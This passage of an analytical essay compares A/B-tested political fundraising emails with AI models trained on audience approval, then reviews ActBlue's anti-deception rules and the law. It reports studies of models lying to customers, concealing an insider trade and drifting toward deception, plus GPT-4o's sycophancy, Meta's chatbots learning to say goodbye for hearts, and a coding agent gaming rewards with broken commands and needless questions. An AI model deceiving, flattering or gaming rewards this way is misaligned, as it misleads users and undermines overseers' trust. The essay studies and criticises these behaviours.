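The result was different when the researchers trained Llama models to imitate conversations chosen from the 9,000 most persuasive in an earlier study, much as campaign writers copy a winning email. The models did not become detectably more persuasive, and their share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points. Accuracy may have risen because the original conversations came from many models, some of them larger and more accurate than the smaller Llama. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that copying successful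 text always makes writing less honest.

The fall in accuracy doesn't mean that false claims persuade people better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which led the study, cautions against that conclusion in *How do AI models persuade?* The number of factual claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was, and the number of false claims didn't improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for the total. When they told a large Llama model to make up information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model making more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

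Fundraising email may work in a similar way. If donors respond to urgency rather than to lies themselves, a campaign that keeps choosing urgent emails will soon run out of real deadlines and have to invent some, even though false deadlines never did better than real ones in its tests.

Combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training changed opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. Under those conditions, a model made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average across the study was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. A participant would therefore read about seven inaccurate claims per conversation under those conditions, compared with about one across the study.

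Emails probably offer less opportunity for this. A single 200-word message written by GPT-4o changed opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model had a 41% larger effect. A conversation also requires people to keep replying. Participants averaged seven turns though only two were required, but they were being paid to take a survey and may be less patient with a campaign's chatbot.

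### Newer models

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers from four American universities tested 18 models, many released in 2026, as customer-service agents. They first checked that the model knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund to the original card. They then gave the model a private note saying that the company wanted to avoid paying. None of the notes mentioned lying, but the one about refunds said to avoid paying "by any means available", which comes close to permitting it. They counted a false statement to the simulated customer as a lie if the model had answered correctly about the same case beforehand.

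| Model | Lied when it would benefit the company | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.5% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.1% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.1% | 86.4% |

These are averages over customers who began with low, medium and high trust in the agent. Newer models were not always more honest, as Gemini 3.5 Flash lied three times as often as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the note simply asked for accurate service, every model with reported figures lied in at most 2.1% of conversations.

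The table shows how the models respond to an incentive in a prompt, not what they would learn from an audience. To study learning, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations that had ended the way the company wanted. The rate of lying barely changed, going from 51% to between 50% and 53% depending on the training method, though it should have risen if rewarding that outcome selected for lying. Even training on conversations chosen because they contained lies raised the rate only from 47% to between 52% and 55%, which could be chance. One method of training on conversations in which customers got what they were owed clearly reduced lying, to 40%.

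This counts against the idea that rewarding a self-interested outcome will always make a model less honest. But the experiment could easily have missed an effect. For the simplest method, the results are consistent with anything from an 8-point drop in lying to a 9-point rise. Only 10% of the untrained model's conversations had ended with the outcome the company wanted, so the model had few examples to learn from.

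The reward also did not depend on the customer's approval. A model could earn it by issuing store credit without giving a false reason. If lying and reward were only weakly correlated, the selection model would predict little change in lying.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Evolving Deception*. They had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. GPT-4o played the client and chose the winner. Afterward, each model reviewed the session, including its rival's bids, and rewrote its own instructions to do better next time. The model's parameters didn't change, so the process was more like a copywriter revising a template than training.

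When the instructions said nothing about deception, the revision raised the models' win rates from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of turns containing a false claim rose for all six models, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. Some of the improvement in win rates may have come from seeing what a rival offered rather than from the false claims.

The paper's subtitle, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins", claims more than these results support. At least 84% of sessions with each model already contained a falsehood before the revision, so the revision didn't introduce deception. A single revision also can't show that deception would remain the best strategy over many rounds.

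Models instructed to be honest when revising their strategy could also win, and Gemini won every contest this way. But by the study's count, Gemini and Kimi made more distinct false claims per session with this instruction (5.3 or 5.4) than models that revised without it (about 3.7).

The finding about new scenarios is more persuasive. Ying and colleagues took strategies developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every contest with deceptive strategies, while Qwen won only two thirds with its honesty-guided strategy. This is plausible, because a bidder can exaggerate its abilities for any contract, whereas an honest case depends on what the bidder can do. But the simulated client could not check the claims, and bidders had no reputation to lose.

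### Deceptive text without a deceptive strategy

Ying and colleagues also treat the models' written reflections as evidence that the models chose to deceive. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects to this kind of inference. Suppose one coin flip determines whether a program prints that it will trade on inside information, and another determines whether it prints that it will tell the user or hide the trade. A quarter of the time, the program will print a plan to trade illegally and hide it, though nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. A model's later explanation may likewise be made up to fit what it has already done.

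Shkolnikov tested the objection on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in a simulated insider trade. The models leaned more toward hiding the trade's source when the manager didn't already know it, by 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. So their answers depended partly on whether the manager could be misled.

Giving a model a motive to hide the source had much less effect than giving it a strategy for doing so. Adding the strategy to the prompt raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that these experiments can't show that a model came up with a deceptive strategy by itself, because the strategy may come from the prompt or from its training text.

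The objection matters less for *Moloch's Bargain* than it might seem. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The word may have come from descriptions of similar products in the model's training text, and training on the audience's choices may have made such additions more common. This could happen without a deceptive strategy, just as Smaldino and McElreath's simulated labs didn't have to cheat.

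If a model has learned only a few misleading phrases, a new reward may be enough to remove them, but a general habit of misleading people could carry over into other tasks. Williams and colleagues found some evidence of such a habit. A model they had trained only to give advice about risky behavior also lied about failed bookings when they tested it in the booking setting. This didn't happen between every pair of settings, and it doesn't show that the model intended to deceive, but it does show that the problem can spread beyond the task in which it was rewarded.

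### How far to trust simulated audiences and small models

The simulations are better evidence of what training can do than of how often it will happen. El and Zou's results depend on how they described the audience. The 20 personas in their main audience came from a collection of character biographies, and the paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For a second audience, they gave GPT-4o-mini only each person's age, sex, education and income, and whether they lived in a city.

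With this second audience, training still made the models' texts more popular and increased populist rhetoric and misrepresentation. But disinformation didn't change on average in the speeches, and it fell in three of four cases in the social media posts. Across all the measures, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons for the first audience and 13 of 20 for the second. Changing how researchers described imaginary people removed most of the increase in disinformation, so the experiment can't predict what real voters would reward.

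Simulated people also judge a text without checking its claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know a claim is false and penalize it. This difference matters less for a fundraising email, at least in the first six hours, because few recipients can check whether a matching donor exists. The simulation is least realistic after that, when real donors may learn to ignore the sender.

Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice, so their results show that training can find such users but not how common they are. Bonica's findings about captive donors suggest that small, unusually responsive groups exist. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to individuals added less than one point to persuasion on average. That suggests most people respond in similar ways, though a few could respond very differently without changing the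 average much.

Real people can reward deception as well. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. Researchers could run these experiments partly because the tasks were less dangerous than therapy. It would be hard to justify repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might encourage drug use to see whether users approve.

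These experiments used small models, so they probably overstate the problem for some of today's models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in *Moloch's Bargain*, lied to customers in about half of the 2026 customer-service tests, whereas GPT-5.5 never did. If a model writes fewer deceptive drafts to begin with, selection has fewer to favor. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues' scoring model added only 0.6 points on average when they used it on leading commercial models, and they suggest that those models' replies may vary less. But a more capable model could find subtler tactics that the graders in these experiments would miss.

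Outside researchers also can't freely train the most advanced models. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election texts but accepted the sales pitches and social media posts. Training made the sales pitches more popular, but El and Zou reported only win rates for this model, so it is unknown whether the pitches also became less honest.

Grading is another weak point, because most of these studies use one language model to judge another. For each kind of harm, El and Zou had people check 20 examples, including ten that GPT-4o had not flagged, and these reviewers mostly agreed with GPT-4o. But when GPT-4o flags only 1 or 2% of all texts, checking ten unflagged texts reveals little about how many cases it missed.

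I put the most weight on the fall in accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and the least on small changes in El and Zou's sales pitches.

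## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and user ratings as a training signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and got them.

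OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, then tested it on a small group of users, who liked it. Because this feedback came from real people, the incident lacks the main weakness of the simulated-user experiments, in which researchers decided what the audience would reward.

### How user ratings entered the training

The fullest account of the update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal,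 "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't explain what the primary signal measures.

A training signal can lose influence without becoming less accurate if its share of the total score falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply about the cafe scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total and user ratings make up the rest, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If the primary signal's share drops to 70%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68.

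The same example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Cutting the primary signal's share from 80% to 75% would leave the honest reply ahead, but a second cut of the same size would not. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and then combines them. This update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have played a part.

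### The version that won the test

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update "generally looked good", and so did an A/B test on a small number of users. Such tests compare ratings, preferences between two replies, and usage patterns. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

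The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and its account is more specific about what users' approval meant. Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, a version called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the rate at which users returned had by then become an important measure for his team.

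Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the Times's report suggests that the warning was clearer than a vague feeling.

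OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once, and late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

That earlier version, called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in math, science and coding. The DeepLearning.AI article says OpenAI restored a version from November 2024, but the Times's account fits better with OpenAI's statement that it went back to the previous version.

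### How much one incident can show

If GG was already sycophantic, the reward signal that OpenAI added in April can't be the only cause. A Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), suggests that the sycophancy began earlier. The article reports that an internal shift toward user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and greatly increased daily use. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump".

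ChatGPT collected much of that feedback by showing users two replies and asking which they preferred, millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on it did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, according to Schechner and colleagues, and some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using the signals because the model was so popular.

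The most credible parts of OpenAI's account are its embarrassing admissions that users in the test liked the flattering model and that the company put their response ahead of its own testers' doubts. The Times's sources confirm both. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain. Employees also told the Times that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they may all have learned this from the same internal review. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the model with and without the new signal. Sycophancy may also have sources other than user feedback. A 2022 Anthropic study, which the DeepLearning.AI article quotes, found that training on human feedback in general "does not train away sycophancy" and may encourage it.

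OpenAI also gave no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred HH or whether a few heavy users decided the result. Nor can they tell from one incident how common the problem is, because a slightly less flattering update might cause no outcry and get no public explanation.

The incident is also poor evidence about the worst harms linked to ChatGPT. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine went to the hospital and three died. HH was the default for only about four days, so it can't explain crises that lasted for weeks or months, though GG and other versions might.

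### Ratings and return visits at other companies

OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that isolates the effect of training on user approval, but Meta ran one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' approval. Users can add a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model, which predicts a score for each reply, on a million replies with and without hearts. They then combined its score with scores for helpfulness, weighted at 0.7, and safety, weighted at 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

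| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. A message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

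Since only the weight differed, this is much better evidence than the GPT-4o incident that training on ratings changes how a model writes. The researchers did not measure sycophancy, so it doesn't show that such training produces it. They did find that their reward model distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies and sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, so training on hearts alone would do little to make a model accurate or careful. The researchers write in the paper's introduction that the 28% increase in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

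A 28% increase also amounts to only 280 more hearts per million replies. With either version, about 99.9% of replies got no heart, and the test doesn't show whether those users were pleased, indifferent or annoyed. As with donations, a small part of the audience therefore decides which version wins. The biggest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

A second Meta team judged its models by engagement over a longer series of updates. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public between August 2024 and April 2025, testing each for seven days. The team measured how many days people used the characters and how much active users used them. Seven of the eight versions improved on both measures, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

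Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than any successful version had, yet real users engaged with it slightly less. The model had learned to raise its reward model score, partly by using far more emojis, rather than to write replies people liked better. Afterward, the team treated any win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

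The live test exposed the problem with version 12 because users liked it less than the reward model had predicted, but it would not have exposed the problem with HH, which users liked more. An A/B test can show that a reward model has predicted people's reactions wrongly, but a version that is bad for people will still do well in the test if they react well to it.

Nie and colleagues also tried thumbs-up ratings and found them unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give them at the end of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common, and the team recognized this as the problem OpenAI had described. Users also seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer. The team therefore based the main reward on the choices of paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies, and used predicted ratings only to help select training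 examples. But the team still aimed for engagement, and the reply qualities it tracked, such as emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, did not include flattery or honesty. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Some of that increase may be a real improvement, since users dislike being lectured.

Advertising is an even closer parallel to campaign email. Facebook advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for the same ad. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on the click rates from such tests, then used the reward model to train AdLlama, a model that writes ads. Test results that advertisers once used to choose their own texts now also shape the ads AdLlama writes for others.

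User feedback seems less risky when users can check the work. Programmers, for example, soon find out if code they accepted fails. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject, and releases new versions several times a day. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions.

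Cursor trains a coding agent called Composer on users' responses, with a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, Composer's edits became 2.28% more likely to be kept, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But models also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands, and to put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions. Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite effect, discouraging clarifying questions, so the distortion depends on what each company measures.

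### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, check models more closely against its guidelines, and let volunteers try some updates early. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed "short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities.

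Users got a choice of ChatGPT personalities in 2025. OpenAI also appears to test for sycophancy now. In August 2025, it listed less sycophancy among the advances in its new model, GPT-5. *GPT-5 is supposed to be nicer now* (Ha, 2025) reports that when users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it warmer and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. The Times reports that outside researchers, including Stanford psychiatrists, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

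OpenAI has partly kept its promise to explain updates. It was still publishing notes on changes to ChatGPT in September 2026. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on October 3 reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%, but OpenAI published the addendum more than three weeks after the update.

OpenAI's promises about release decisions are harder to check. The clearest evidence of change would be OpenAI blocking a release because testers disliked a model that users preferred. There appears to be no report that it has done so since, though such a decision could easily stay private.

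OpenAI continued to train on user feedback after the GPT-4o update. In GPT-5, it used feedback and measurements of whether answers were correct to train the component that chooses which model answers a question. In December 2025, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues write that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, he also wanted OpenAI's models to top LM Arena, a public ranking based on which of two replies users prefer. Using feedback doesn't break a promise, since it can be useful in training if other signals keep it in check. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much weight it now gives to ratings, or how it measures long-term satisfaction.

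OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be perhaps 100,000 people. Some of them described it as a companion that understood them.

### How the update compares with a campaign email

The two kinds of test have a similar structure:

| | Campaign email | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Drafts and subject lines | Replies during training, then whole versions of the model |
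| Whose response counts | Recipients who donate | Users who rate replies, choose between them or come back |
| When success is counted | Within hours | At once for ratings, over days for return visits |
| Who can reject a winner | The candidate or senior staff | The executives who approve releases |
| What the result changes | The email, and perhaps later drafts | The model that writes every later reply |

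The last row shows the most important difference. If Ellen Hart's staff choose the email from Megan, they still know how to write a plain one, and they can delete the invented match while keeping the rest. Training changes the model that writes the text. A habit that earns high ratings in casual chat can then appear in a conversation about an eating disorder, and OpenAI couldn't simply remove the flattery from GG and keep the better math. It could add instructions against flattery, as it did that Sunday, but it still decided to replace HH. A campaign can't take back an email it has sent, but OpenAI could replace HH for everyone within a day or so.

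In both cases, people who object to the version that wins a test are arguing from an impression against a number. OpenAI's reasoning in April resembled that of Barack Obama's email staff, who concluded from their data that sending more emails did no harm.

The GPT-4o update is another reason to doubt that a longer test would be enough to stop misleading email. OpenAI measured whether users came back each day as well as their immediate reactions, and HH did better on both. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later, though people who like a chatbot would probably do both.

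In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more. Either way, a test based on return visits would count these users as successes, much as donation totals count Bonica's captive donors as successes.

But flattery differs from fundraising deceit. A fake donation match uses a false statement of fact to get money. Praise for a bad business idea is an opinion, which the user can ignore and which may cost them nothing. It becomes deception when it convinces someone that the idea is good, and it can then cost them more than any donation. Some users also want warmth and know what they are getting, whereas few donors would choose a match that doesn't exist.

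OpenAI also has more reason than most campaigns to protect people's trust, since it needs them to keep using and paying for ChatGPT. It decided to withdraw HH two days after the rollout finished, while the DCCC kept its style for years despite complaints. That incentive works when users notice a problem and dislike it, as many did with HH, but it is weaker when they like the problem. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI's finance chief told investors that use of ChatGPT had cooled and connected this to decisions that reduced harmful replies. In October 2025, Turley warned employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

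## What has been tried to stop misleading messages from winning

An A/B test will keep selecting misleading text as long as that text gets the better response. Campaigns, platforms and AI developers have tried banning such text, filtering it out before it reaches recipients, scoring it on something other than the first reaction, and letting someone reject the winning version. Under any of these measures, misleading text can keep its advantage by changing form, as when a campaign replaces a fake donation match with a fake membership.

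### ActBlue's rules

In December 2024, more than a hundred Democratic strategists warned ActBlue in a letter that pressure tactics such as fake deadlines could alienate the party's base. ActBlue handles most Democratic online fundraising, so its rules bind nearly all Democratic campaigns at once, whereas a campaign that gives up a profitable trick alone may lose money to the campaigns that keep it. ActBlue's chief executive, Regina Wallace-Jones, announced new rules in an August 2025 email quoted in The Connector's *Bad News and Good News on the Fundraising Front*. She wrote that supporters who feel misled "don't just unsubscribe from one organization" but often stop giving altogether.

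ActBlue now bans "false or unsubstantiated claims" in fundraising texts and emails, including fake voting records, nonexistent memberships that are about to expire, and unverified donation matches. Groups need permission to use a Democratic candidate's name or picture, though ActBlue mostly enforces this after someone complains. Every message must include the group's full name or an established acronym somewhere, but an email can still list its sender as "Megan".

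The rule on matches is the most detailed. ActBlue's *Matching Program Standards* accept money that a donor has pledged to give only if small donors give too. They reject matches paid from earlier small gifts or from an existing budget. If Ellen Hart's campaign used ActBlue, it would have to show on request the source of the $144,000 promised in the email from Megan, which makes it harder to inflate a match.

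But the standards also allow money that a large donor has designated for matching, and they don't require the donor to withhold it if nobody else gives. Hart's campaign could ask its usual large donors to label their gifts as matching funds. It could then tell Dana, with documents to prove it, that supporters will match her $25, even though the campaign would receive the same money from them if she gave nothing.

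The rules on memberships have a similar gap. ActBlue's *Membership Program Standards* forbid warning people that a membership is about to expire if there is no such program or they never joined it. Under the standards, a model program offers benefits, which can include a digital card or an exclusive email list. A group that wants to send renewal notices can sign up its donors, email them a card, and then truthfully warn them that their membership is about to lapse.

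The policy does not mention deadlines, although the strategists had complained about them. An invented deadline should count as a false claim, but Josh Nelson, who runs the advertising platform Civic Shout and helped lead the push for new rules, told Sludge that "sometimes they're considered a false claim, sometimes they aren't". A campaign can also set itself a goal for midnight, which makes the deadline real in a sense. This version of Hart's email would probably comply:

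> From: Megan, Hart for Congress
>
> Subject: your donor record
>
> Dana, I just went through today's donor list and didn't see your name. Ellen Hart has asked you three times. A group of supporters has set aside $50,000 to match gifts like yours, and we need to reach our goal by MIDNIGHT.

The compliant email now has a funded donation match and identifies Megan's employer, but it still uses guilt and urgency. If those two tactics raised most of the money, it will raise almost as much as the original.

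### Enforcement and its results

ActBlue usually first explains the violation to the group, and removes the group only if the violation continues or is serious. It has published four reports on this work: *Our Progress on Account Use Policy Enforcement*, *Protecting the Movement* (2026), *Reinforcing Trust* (2026) and *Building Trust with Clarity* (2026).

| Report | Permanently removed | Brought into compliance | Being monitored |
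|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 16 | 44 | 96 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27 | 24 | 72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 7 | 18 | 84 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9 | 57 | 82 |

In total, ActBlue made 59 removals on a platform with thousands of users. It also turned away 63 applicants. Many of the removals may have had little to do with wording, because the first report lists irresponsible use of donations as the most common reason. None of the reports breaks the violations down by type, so outsiders can't tell how many false donation-matching claims ActBlue found.

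Campaigns & Elections' *Memo Calls on ActBlue to Ramp Up Enforcement of New Policies* describes a September 2025 memo in which Nelson and another organizer, Haley Bash, complained of inconsistent enforcement and a "convoluted" process for reporting violations. They asked for quarterly counts of complaints, warnings and suspensions. ActBlue now reports every quarter, but it has said only that it reviewed "hundreds" of reports in the first three months.

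The company's best evidence of a change in behavior is that groups created 92% fewer new matching forms in the two weeks after the November 2025 election than the average for previous cycles. The rule probably caused some of that drop. But 2025 had no federal general election, so if the average includes presidential or midterm years, groups would have created fewer forms even without the rule. The figure also doesn't count emails that promise a match but link to an ordinary donation form.

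Some of the party's committees seemed to carry on as before. On October 11, 2025, the DSCC emailed a Sludge reporter that it was his last chance to update his membership before midnight, for $5. The committee has a program for large donors, which starts at $44,300, but Sludge found no sign of a $5 membership program. The DCCC was promising matches of up to 400%. ActBlue would not tell Sludge whether these emails broke its rules, but said that many organizations run legitimate membership programs.

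Other Democrats started to advertise their honesty. Campaigns & Elections' *Democrats Reckon With Digital Fundraising Tactics Ahead of 2026* describes an email from Representative Pramila Jayapal with the subject line "nothing will ever make us treat you like this". The email showed screenshots of other groups' texts, including one that promised an "800% MATCH". The Democratic National Committee sent a cease-and-desist letter to a PAC called National Democrats, which ActBlue had just removed, and then told its own supporters about the letter in a fundraising email. If such appeals raise money, testing could favor honesty, at least until dishonest senders make the same claim. No results from these emails appear to be public.

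Eight days before the 2026 midterms, Yglesias was still calling scammy fundraising a big problem. Gaba (2026), in *HALLELUJAH!! ActBlue adds a feature I've been wanting for years!*, wrote that unwanted messages had reached "critical mass" during the cycle. Both are impressions, and Gaba was complaining more about the number of messages than their honesty. Bonica's finding that spam PACs' income grew in late 2025 is firmer evidence that the rules didn't quickly cut off the money.

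Nobody appears to have counted false claims in Democratic emails before and after August 2025. Republican emails from the same months would make a good comparison, since ActBlue's rules don't apply to them. They still contained doubtful claims. The polemic *Republican fundraising messages are laden with fraudulent promises* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) quotes an "emergency" email in which the National Republican Senatorial Committee claimed, without giving a source for the poll, that Republicans were "DOWN BY 8%".

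Republican fundraisers also face looser public rules. The posting policy in WinRed's *End User Terms of Use* (2020) forbids impersonation but doesn't mention donation matches, memberships or deadlines, though committees that raise money also accept separate terms. According to the public terms, WinRed does not review material before it appears. WinRed lets users add other candidates to their donation pages without asking those candidates. A candidate who objects can attach a disclaimer to the pages or contact support.

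ActBlue has since tried two measures that don't require anyone to judge an email's wording. Its donation forms now carry a badge showing whether the money goes to a candidate, an official party group or a PAC. An email can mislead readers about this, but they will see the badge before paying unless they give through a one-click link without looking at the form. The other measure limits who gets the emails. Election law requires ActBlue to pass on donors' names and mailing addresses, but not their email addresses or phone numbers. Since November 2026, people who run pages that collect for several candidates have been able to withhold this additional contact information, as Gaba had urged. The setting is off by default and isn't available on single-recipient pages, which most campaigns use.

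### Why the law rarely reaches an exaggeration

Some fundraising lies are crimes. *The Perils of Fundraising Using the Disinformation of the Big Lie* explains that federal wire fraud covers any scheme to defraud people through electronic communications that cross state lines, as most fundraising emails and texts do. But criminal fraud requires intent, so prosecutors have to show that the sender knew the claim was false and used it to get money. They could show this for James Bell, who promised fivefold matches on donations to fake PACs.

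It is much harder with a real campaign. Hart's staff could say that "midnight" referred to their own goal. The person who wrote the email may never have asked whether the matching donors existed. Dana's $25 went to the candidate she wanted to help, so her loss is hard to define. A warning that democracy will be ruined without her gift is a prediction, which nobody can prove false when the email is sent.

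Companies that sell products face a stricter standard. In *45's Fundraising Appeals*, an advertising lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reviewed one of Trump's appeals as if it were a commercial ad. The appeal promised "ALL GIFTS 1000%-MATCHED". According to the review, an advertising claim may count as false if it misleads as few as 20% of the people it is aimed at. That test depends on what readers believe instead of what the sender intended, so it would suit fundraising emails well. But political appeals are not commercial advertising, and American courts protect political speech more strongly.

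Election law deals mostly with who pays. The FEC requires a political committee that sends more than 500 similar emails to include a notice of who paid for them, but this requirement doesn't cover whether the rest of the email is true. In one case, complainants accused WinRed of fraud and elder abuse over a series of contributions from one donor. WinRed answered that the donor had given voluntarily and that the complaint alleged no violation of election law. The FEC's *EPS Dismissal Report* on the case describes the scoring system the agency uses to decide which complaints to pursue, based partly on the amount of money involved. A deception that takes $25 from each of a thousand people is likely to score low, especially if only one of them complains.

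State consumer law has had more success with pre-checked donation boxes, which cost some donors thousands of dollars. The attorneys general of Connecticut, Maryland, Minnesota and New York opened an inquiry into WinRed. WinRed sued to stop the inquiry, arguing in a statement reproduced in its *Now Live* that "Federal law – not state law" governs federal political committees. A federal appeals court ruled against WinRed in 2023. Pre-checked boxes are easier to regulate than misleading wording because investigators can see whether the campaign checked the box in advance.

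The biggest legal disputes over ActBlue concern where the money comes from. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Investigates Unlawful Straw Donor and Foreign Contributions* (2025) announced an investigation into foreign gifts and straw donors, people who give someone else's money in their own name. It alleges that within 30 days ActBlue received hundreds of prepaid-card donations from foreign internet addresses. The Texas Tribune reports that Texas has sued ActBlue over gift cards and prepaid cards under the state's deceptive-practices law. Even if both efforts succeeded, they would not change whether an email can legally invent a donation match.

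### Spam filters

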